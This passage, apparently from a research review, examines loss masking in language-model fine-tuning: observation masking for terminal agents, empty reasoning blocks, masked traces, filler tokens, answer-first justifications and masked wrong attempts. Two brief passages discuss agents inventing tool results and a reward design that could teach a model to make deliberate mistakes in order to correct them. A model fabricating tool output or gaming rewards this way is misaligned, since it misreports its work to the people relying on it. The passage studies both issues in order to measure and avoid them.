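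| Both for 100 steps, then actions only | 8.4 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 19.1 |
| Actions and shuffled observations | 3.7 | 9.0 | not given | not given |
| Actions and unrelated log files | 7.9 | 16.9 | not given | not given |
| Observations only | 0.0 | 0.0 | not given | not given |

The sequential version trained on the same observations for just as long, but lost most of the advantage at pass@8. At pass@16 it scored 23.6, the same as the action-only model. Dropping the observations after the first 100 of 781 steps didn't work either. This suggests the model has to keep predicting observations while it learns to act, because later action-only training otherwise gradually removes the benefit.

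In the shuffled version, each action is followed by an observation from some other trajectory. Pass@1 fell by more than half, and after an error the model repeated its previous command 76% of the time, compared with 52% for ActObs. But shuffling changes the model's input as well as its prediction targets. An agent trained on meaningless feedback would learn to ignore feedback even if the loss covered only its actions. Training on the shuffled data with loss only on actions would separate the two effects.

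The unrelated logs matched ActObs at pass@1 after SFT. Neither they nor the shuffled observations have a published GRPO result, which is a serious gap because the benefit of ActObs appears only after GRPO. Including observations also reduces the weight on actions, as prompt loss does. When observations make up 45% of the tokens, each action token counts for just over half as much as before. Unrelated logs of the same length reduce that weight equally, so applying GRPO to the model trained on them would show how much of the later gain comes from the lower weight on actions.

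Varying λ gives ActObs some support. As λ rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, pass@8 after GRPO rose from 21.0 to 21.3, 22.5 and 23.6, while pass@1 fell from 12.3 to 11.4, 11.0 and 11.0. No single step is large enough to rule out chance, but the order matches the theory. A developer whose agent gets only one attempt at each task would do better with the usual mask (λ = 0) at this size.

### Gradients and entropy

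Zhang and colleagues explain the results by comparing two gradients, one from the action tokens and one from the observation tokens, on 256 held-out trajectories. Before fine-tuning, the gradients point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83, where 1 means the same direction. Within 10 to 20 steps, the similarity falls to about zero. From then on, a small update that improves the prediction of actions barely changes the prediction of observations.

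By the end of training, the observation gradient is about 41 times as large as the action gradient with action-only training, and about half as large with ActObs. Action-only training makes the model worse at predicting terminal output than it was before fine-tuning, while ActObs makes it better. Part of the improvement comes from a fixed phrase at the start of every observation, but the ActObs model also predicts error messages and other varied text better.

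This is good evidence that the usual mask lets a model forget how terminals behave, but weaker evidence that forgetting is what limits GRPO. Training on any text shrinks its gradient, so a large gradient ratio between masked and trained text is expected whether or not the masked text is useful.

The other part of the explanation is entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token. After GRPO, the 8B model's average entropy on its own attempts was 0.779 with ActObs and 0.716 without it. The extra uncertainty appears late in each command, where the model chooses file paths and settings. One task that only the ActObs model solved required starting a virtual machine. The model tried 128, 512 and then 1,024 megabytes of memory until the machine worked, and none of the lower-entropy attempts included this sequence.

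More randomness alone doesn't produce the benefit. Zhang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of the action-only model until its entropy matched that of ActObs, but its scores changed by at most 0.7 points and it solved no additional tasks. SFT with shuffled observations also raised entropy, but the resulting model was much worse.

Kakkar and colleagues fine-tuned a model partly on traces written with the correct database query in view, for questions the model had failed in all 16 attempts. This raised pass@16 from 76.9% to 81.3%, and it remained at 81.9% after reinforcement learning. The wider coverage was therefore visible before reinforcement learning began. With ActObs at 8B, by contrast, pass@16 after SFT was lower than with the usual mask, so a developer choosing between the two checkpoints by their scores would have picked the one trained with the usual mask.

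### Predicting an observation is different from rewarding it

ECHO, which Shrivastava and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains on observations during reinforcement learning itself. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method adds a loss for predicting the next observation, with a weight of 0.05, on the model's own attempts. This may look like the unmasked training that failed in Search-R1, but the gradients at an observation token differ:

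Unmasked reinforcement learning: A · ∇ log p(o)

ActObs or ECHO: λ · ∇ log p(o), with λ > 0

Weighting the loss on observations by the advantage A would make the model worse at predicting them whenever A is negative. ECHO therefore leaves the reward term unchanged and adds a separate prediction task with a weight λ that is always positive, so the model learns to predict observations whether or not the attempt succeeded.

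In Zhang and colleagues' runs, ECHO's results were mixed. Starting from action-only SFT, it raised the 8B model's pass@16 by 2.2 points compared with GRPO but lowered its pass@1 by 2.7. Starting from ActObs, it raised pass@1 by 0.4 and lowered pass@16 by 2.3. At 4B, it also erased the ActObs model's advantage in code editing.

The results for and against the mask are compatible because they concern different losses. Search-R1 and ZeroSearch show that applying the reward to observations is harmful, while ActObs applies a prediction loss to them during SFT and leaves them out of GRPO. The kind of observation may also matter, because terminal output often follows from the command and the state of the machine, whereas an encyclopaedia passage contains facts that the query doesn't determine. Learning to predict such passages may teach a search agent little about how to search, and the ActObs experiments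 trained only on terminal data.

### Masking the decision to look

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, report a large drop in performance from "observation masking", but they use the term to mean excluding from the loss turns in which the agent only inspects its surroundings, for example by printing a file or listing a folder. The usual mask would keep those commands in the loss because the model wrote them. The commands and their output stayed in the context.

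Without loss on these turns, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 20.6% to 13.8% for Qwen3-32B and from 10.5% to 3.8% for Qwen3-8B, which had scored 2.5% before training. The models apparently don't learn to make inspections just by reading the results.

This mask also removed about 40% of the turns from the loss, so Yang and colleagues ran a comparison in which every mask kept an average of 6.5 of the 7.3 turns per trajectory. Qwen3-32B scored 19.7% when they masked inspections of files unrelated to later actions, 19.1% when they masked inspections at random, and 17.2% (17.6% in their text) when they masked inspections that a later action relied on. The scores average three trials of 89 tasks, so the gap between random and relevant masking is only about five successes in 267 attempts.

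A separate experiment without masking also supports training on the agent's requests for information. When Yang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to inspect files thoroughly before changing anything, the Qwen3-32B student trained on its trajectories improved from 15.4% to 19.5%. The experiment does not show whether to train on the replies to those requests.

### Invented tool results

The ActObs experiments give only indirect evidence about the original fear that SFT would teach models to write terminal output in place of commands. Terminal-Bench scores attempts that fail because of the model's formatting as zero. If ActObs had often caused this problem, scores should have fallen sharply, but pass@1 after SFT fell by only 0.1 points at 4B and 1.3 at 8B. The model trained only on observations solved nothing, but its score doesn't show what it wrote.

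None of these experiments reports how often a model makes up a tool result, and a score can miss the subtler cases. For example, a model might describe a file it never opened, in otherwise well-formed reasoning, and still issue a valid command. One test could count the results claimed in the model's own turns that no tool returned, and compare the counts for models trained with and without loss on observations. Another could turn off the rule that stops the model after a tool call and count how often it writes the tool's reply itself.

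## Masking parts of the model's own output: reasoning, answers and mistakes

Developers mask search results and terminal output because the model will never have to write them. Some text that the model does write can also be a poor training target, such as an empty reasoning section or a wrong first attempt that is later corrected. The masked text stays in the input, so the mask determines which conditional probability the model learns.

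| Masked | Trained | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|
| An empty reasoning block | answer | p(answer given question and empty block) |
| A real trace | answer | p(answer given question and trace) |
| The answer | explanation | p(explanation given question and answer) |
| A wrong first attempt | critique and correction | p(correction given question and wrong attempt) |
| A sentence that relies on missing guidance | rest of the trace | p(rest given question and that sentence) |

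### Empty reasoning blocks

Reasoning models usually write their traces in a separate block between two markers. Most fine-tuning datasets have no traces, so a developer must either leave the block empty or omit it. Either way, ordinary training teaches the model to go straight to the answer. Twist and colleagues call the result reasoning-trace collapse. They measure it with the valid-reasoning rate, the share of responses whose trace is complete, not empty, and clearly separate from the answer.

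They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. The target responses explained their answers but had no separate reasoning trace. Each table cell gives the valid-reasoning rate and then the accuracy on 256 new chemistry questions, both in percent. "Ordinary" training uses each model's default for missing reasoning, which is an empty reasoning block for Qwen3-8B and no block for the others.

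| Model | Before | Ordinary | Empty block masked | Empty block and question masked | Teacher's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 / 28.9 | 0.0 / 54.1 | 81.4 / 42.8 | 83.0 / 45.1 | 99.2 / 50.8 |
| Nemotron-7B | 73.0 / 34.0 | 0.0 / 53.5 | 75.4 / 44.3 | 82.0 / 50.0 | 97.9 / 44.7 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57.4 / 32.4 | 0.2 / 54.5 | 61.7 / 41.8 | 53.7 / 38.9 | 98.2 / 55.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 83.6 / 23.8 | 59.2 / 19.9 | 61.9 / 20.7 | 71.3 / 31.8 | 23.6 / 10.9 |

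After ordinary training, three of the models had almost stopped reasoning about chemistry, yet their accuracy had risen by 20 to 25 points. The training would have looked successful to anyone who measured only accuracy. Qwen3-8B's valid-reasoning rate fell quickly, to about 10% after 400 of the 2,000 training steps and to zero by step 700.

The drawback appeared on other subjects. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's valid-reasoning rate fell from 98.4% to 60.2% and its accuracy from 95.3% to 79.5%. When it wrote a valid trace, it was right 98.4% of the time, so the training seems to have reduced how often it reasoned more than how well, though the problems on which it still reasoned may have been easier. Olmo-3-7B fell from 96.5% to 41.4%, mostly because it stopped partway through its traces, while Nemotron-7B hardly changed. When Twist and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mathematics instead of chemistry,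 it also stopped reasoning on GSM8K.

The choice between an empty block and no block also matters. Omitting the block kept Qwen3-8B at 96.3% on GSM8K, while Olmo-3-7B and Llama-R1-8B kept more of their reasoning with an empty block. For all three models, the default was the more damaging option.

### What the mask preserves

With the empty block masked, the student is no longer trained to close it immediately. It still learns to answer right after an empty block, although at inference it will usually write a trace first. This creates another mismatch between training and inference, but much of the chemistry the student learned still carried over.

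The masked models scored lower on chemistry than the ones that had stopped reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, unfinished traces account for nearly all of the gap. The masked model left 18% of its traces unfinished. Of its responses with a valid trace, 52.5% were correct, close to the 54.1% that Qwen3-8B scored without reasoning. The unfinished traces may come from harder questions, so finishing them might not close the gap completely.

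The two masks differ only in whether the question counts towards the loss, so comparing them is another test of prompt loss. Three models did better on chemistry without prompt loss and one did worse. Each score has an error margin of about seven points, so only Olmo-3-7B's 11-point difference is worth noting.

On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stayed at or near their original accuracy with either mask. A high valid-reasoning rate doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its accuracy. With the empty block masked, Llama-R1-8B wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% before fine-tuning to 71.7%.

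GPT-5-mini wrote the teacher traces. It was given each question with its correct response and summarised the steps between them, so the traces are answer-conditioned. It produced usable traces for 90% of the examples, and the rest were used in training without one. After this training, three students reasoned on at least 97% of chemistry questions, a much higher share than with masking. Qwen3-8B and Llama-R1-8B were also more accurate than with either mask, but Nemotron-7B was not.

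For Olmo-3-7B, the teacher's traces were the worst option. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21.1%, and the unfinished traces there ended early instead of reaching the length limit. Twist and colleagues suspect an interaction with the reinforcement learning in Olmo's original training, but they haven't tested this.

A trace that guesses an answer and then defends it also counts as valid, so this rate would not fall if a model committed to an answer early, as Lee and colleagues found in students trained on hinted traces. A developer with no traces has good reason to mask the empty block, since doing so has no drawback, but needs other measures to find out whether the surviving reasoning is good.

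### Training only the decision that follows a trace

If a dataset includes traces, a developer can mask them and train only on the answers. Mendi and Bent (2026) tried this in *Why2Speak*, where an assistant follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right about 13% of the time.

They wanted the assistant's reasoning to show how it reached its decision, so they avoided answer-conditioned traces, which they regard as "post hoc by construction". Instead, they had Qwen3-8B reason without hints, kept the traces that led to the right decision, and computed the loss only on the decision. This amounts to one round of STaR without hints and with the traces masked.

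The scores below are macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives both decisions equal weight, even though one is much rarer. The percentages in the last three rows are the share of training examples in which speaking was the right decision.

| Training | Reasons before deciding? | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.096 |
| None | yes | 0.536 |
| Decision, no trace | no | 0.620 |
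| Decision, no trace | yes | 0.367 |
| Decision after its own masked trace, 13% | yes | 0.455 |
| Decision after its own masked trace, 38% | yes | 0.372 |
| Decision after its own masked trace, 50% | yes | 0.357 |

Training without traces gave the best score, but only when the model decided without reasoning. When the same model reasoned, it did worse than before training. Training with masked traces avoided part of this problem, since the model still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but its decisions didn't improve.

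Mendi and Bent explain that the filter keeps only cases the model already gets right, so the model gets no training on how to handle the others. Their measurements suggest a second reason. They trained simple classifiers to predict the decision from the model's activations, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.66 before the trace, stayed near that level for the first three quarters of it, and rose to 0.98 at the end, where the model may already have written its decision. The mask excludes the tokens in which the model reaches its decision, and by the time the loss applies, the decision is settled and its probability is close to 1, as with the "10" that followed "= 10" in the arithmetic example.

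They attribute the falling scores to training sets with too many cases where speaking was right, which made the model speak too often. A measure of how well the model ranks the cases, regardless of its threshold for speaking, supports this. It was 0.64 before training and 0.66 after training on the 50% mixture. They also describe performance as stable when the mixture matched real use, but their own figure for that mixture is 0.08 below the untrained model's. The rates in their main comparison imply that speaking was right in only 38 of 400 test cases, so chance could explain some of these differences.

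Hinted traces would supply the missing cases, but they would also introduce the post-hoc reasoning that Mendi and Bent wanted to avoid. They tried GRPO instead, and two versions scored 0.520 and 0.549. At first, about 15 of every 16 groups of attempts gave no gradient because all the attempts in the group earned the same reward. More varied sampling cut that to about 3 in 16, but performance levelled off at the same point, so lack of signal can't have been the only obstacle.

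### Filler that means nothing

In an extreme version of this mask, the "trace" left in the input has no content. Some models answer more accurately when a fixed string, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, comes between the question and the answer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on 13 models that had to answer without reasoning. Counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic. The same string had no effect on Qwen3-235B's accuracy.

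Baherwani and colleagues then tried to transfer the benefit of filler tokens from Claude Opus 4.5 to Qwen3-235B. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the filler, and they trained Qwen3-235B either on the whole output or only on the answer. They also varied the kind of filler and whether the data included problems that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed. Qwen3-235B became better at arithmetic in every version, but it did just as well without the filler. They conclude that the useful computation happens inside Claude Opus 4.5 and that its filler tokens contain nothing to imitate.

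That explains why training on the whole output failed. The failure of the answer-only loss is more informative, because its gradient passes back through the masked positions and could have taught Qwen3-235B to compute something there. It evidently didn't, at least for one student and two kinds of filler. Unlike filler, a real trace contains intermediate results that a student can use, so this failure doesn't show that answer-only training on real traces must fail too.

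Reinforcement learning gave a similar result when Baherwani and colleagues applied the reward only to the answer's tokens. On 10,000 test problems, the trained model scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But masking a trace doesn't guarantee that the model will keep writing the way it did before. When the model could choose its own filler, its choices changed sharply. Within about 30 steps of training on multiplication, it had settled on the names of fruits and colours and the words of the NATO alphabet, although no filler token was ever a training target.

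### Answer first, explanation afterwards

*Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) reverses the usual order by having models answer immediately and justify the answer afterwards. The program can stop the model as soon as it has answered, so the justification adds almost no computation. Just asking for a justification improved accuracy in 99 of 117 comparisons across 13 models and nine benchmarks.

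To train this behaviour, they gave each model about 3,500 mathematics problems with their correct answers and had it write the justifications. With x for the question, y for the answer and c for the justification, the loss is

L = − Σ log p(c_i | x, y, c_1 … c_(i−1))

The question and the answer both have a loss weight of 0. These justifications are answer-conditioned, but the answer comes before them in both training and use, so the student doesn't lose a hint. In use, however, the answer may be wrong. Every answer in the training data was correct, so the data contain no examples of a model starting to justify its answer and finding a mistake.

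Sin and colleagues tested the mask by training three models with and without loss on the answer, three times each. AMC 10 is an American school mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The third column gives the untrained model's score when the prompt asks for a justification.

| Model | Test | Request only, no training | Loss on answer and justification | Loss on justification only | Gain from masking |
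|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | AMC 10 | 10.79 | 9.75 | 10.86 | +1.11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | GPQA | 42.92 | 40.90 | 42.87 | +1.97 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MMLU-Pro | 45.57 | 44.90 | 45.70 | +0.80 |
| Ministral-3-14B | AMC 10 | 15.51 | 14.51 | 16.01 | +1.50 |
| Ministral-3-14B | GPQA | 39.78 | 35.51 | 39.68 | +4.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | MMLU-Pro | 54.57 | 51.43 | 54.91 | +3.48 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | AMC 10 | 33.03 | 32.01 | 33.15 | +1.14 |
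| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | 49.21 | 48.09 | 49.36 | +1.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU-Pro | 53.37 | 51.67 | 53.31 | +1.64 |

The mask helped in all nine settings, by 1.9 points on average, and each difference is statistically significant. Compared with untrained models given the same request (third column), the models trained with the mask scored only 0.1 points higher on average, while those trained on the answer as well scored 1.8 points lower. In these settings, almost the whole gain from masking comes from avoiding the harm done by training on the answer.

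The damage probably occurs because many of the training problems take several steps, and a model that must answer at once can't derive the number. Loss on the answer then trains it to memorise numbers, most strongly where it gave the right number a low probability. Sin and colleagues likewise say that the mask prevents overfitting to the answers.

Training looks better in the paper's main results, where it improves on the request alone in 66 of 90 comparisons. Some of those gains may not hold up in repeated runs. Training raises Qwen3.5-4B's AMC 10 score from 10.79 to 12.36 in the main results, but the model averaged 10.86 over the three runs in the masking experiment.

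### Why a later explanation could help an earlier answer

The model produces the answer before the justification, so it can't condition the answer on the justification. Sin and colleagues argue that a model computes information for later tokens while it produces the current one, so having to justify an answer afterwards affects the answer. Training on the justification could strengthen this effect, because the gradient of the justification's loss reaches the representations from which the model predicts the answer.

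They tested the idea by changing what three models had to write after the answer. The models averaged 33.7 on GPQA when they only had to answer, 32.6 when they added a summary, 34.5 when they added a statement of confidence and 35.9 when they added a justification. Writing more text after the answer is therefore not enough to raise the score, since asking for a summary lowered it slightly.

A simpler possible explanation is that the word "justify" in the prompt leads the model to answer more carefully, without preparing any justification. Telling the model to be careful, without asking it to write anything after the answer, would help separate the two explanations.

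The source of the justifications also matters. Mistral-Small scored 45.2 on GPQA after training on its own justifications and 36.4 after training on a stronger model's, compared with 40.2 for the request alone. This result is for one model, but it agrees with the other evidence that student models learn more easily from text in their own style.

None of this is a substitute for reasoning before the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 48.9% on GSM8K when it answered directly, 49.9% when it had to justify its answer afterwards, and 95.0% when it could think briefly first.

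### Wrong attempts as context for a correction

A developer can add examples that contain a mistake and its correction to train a student to recover from mistakes, but an ordinary loss would also train the student to make the mistake. Filtering examples by their final answers doesn't remove these examples, because their final answers are correct.

Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, train a student model on examples with up to three labelled parts: a first answer, a critique of it and, where needed, a revision. Several models wrote the first answers, and teacher models wrote the critiques and revisions. If the first answer is wrong, they mask it by giving its tokens a loss weight of 0, and give the critique and revision tokens a weight of 1. The student learns p(critique, revision | question, wrong answer) but isn't trained to write the wrong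 answer.

They also control where the student learns to stop. When the critique confirms the first answer, the end token comes right after it. When the critique finds an error, the example continues with the revision. This addresses wasted revisions. In four existing reasoning models, they had found that over 90% of revisions didn't change whether the answer was correct.

The scores below are averages over eight tests, mostly in mathematics.

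| Model | Untrained | SFT with the mask | SFT, then two stages of reinforcement learning | GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.55 | 39.16 | 48.03 | 46.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.05 | 26.53 | 39.75 | 39.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.71 | 29.22 | 34.25 | 31.63 |

Han and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B scored lower after SFT without the mask than after SFT with it, on every benchmark they tried. But even SFT with the mask lowered the model's score by 7.5 points, so here too the mask seems to have limited the damage from fine-tuning.

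SFT did make the models better at judging their own work. Qwen2.5-7B judged its first answers in mathematics correctly 56% of the time before training, 72% after SFT and 87% after the first stage of reinforcement learning. That stage rewarded the first answer and the verdict, and used another mask to leave the revision's tokens out of the update, so that credit for one skill wasn't assigned to another.

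The second stage trains on every token, including those of a wrong first answer that the model later corrects. This could teach the model to make mistakes in order to fix them, and the reward discourages this only slightly. Excluding a formatting bonus, a right first answer left unchanged scores 1, a successful correction 0.9, and an unnecessary revision of a right answer 0.5. GRPO therefore favors an attempt that was right from the start over a corrected one. But if every other attempt fails, the corrected one scores highest, and training reinforces its mistake along with the correction.

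Masking a whole attempt also discards its good parts. If a five-step solution goes wrong at step four, the first three steps are still worth learning. *ROSS* (2026) instead trains on selected spans of old attempts. The hard part is then choosing the spans, since a final-answer check doesn't show where an attempt went wrong.

### Sentences that rely on missing guidance

A trace can also contain sentences that make sense only to a writer with extra information. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization* (November 2026) takes traces written under guidance that the student won't have, and masks or rewrites the sentences that rely on that guidance. Answer-conditioned traces have the same problem. In the earlier number puzzle, "Let us test 41" makes sense only to a writer who already knows the answer.

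Bayes' rule limits a single sentence in the same way as a whole trace, which suggests a way to find such sentences. If the model solves the puzzle 20% of the time from a given point, knowing the answer can make a sensible next sentence at most five times as likely. If the probability of "let us test 41" rises from 1% to 90%, the prompt must account for most of that 90-fold increase. The probability of a sentence that starts with the numbers meeting the first condition might only double, from 30% to 60%, which is well within the limit.

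This test would catch obvious leaks but could miss a weak influence spread across many sentences, like the one Peng and colleagues measured in chat traces. It would also flag some sentences only because they sound more confident than the student would, but masking those does little harm.

If later reasoning steps depend on a sentence that leaks the answer, deleting or rewriting that sentence is safer than masking it. Lee and colleagues deleted the line that first gave the answer away, and their student model recovered most of its lost accuracy. Masking the line would have left it in the input, so the student would have learned to write the later steps with the answer already available.

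Masking could work well in the number puzzle. If a developer masks "41", the student learns to check a candidate against the conditions without being trained to guess the number. The developer could also add a few wrong candidates before the right one, mask them as Han and colleagues mask wrong answers, and train on the checks that rule them out.
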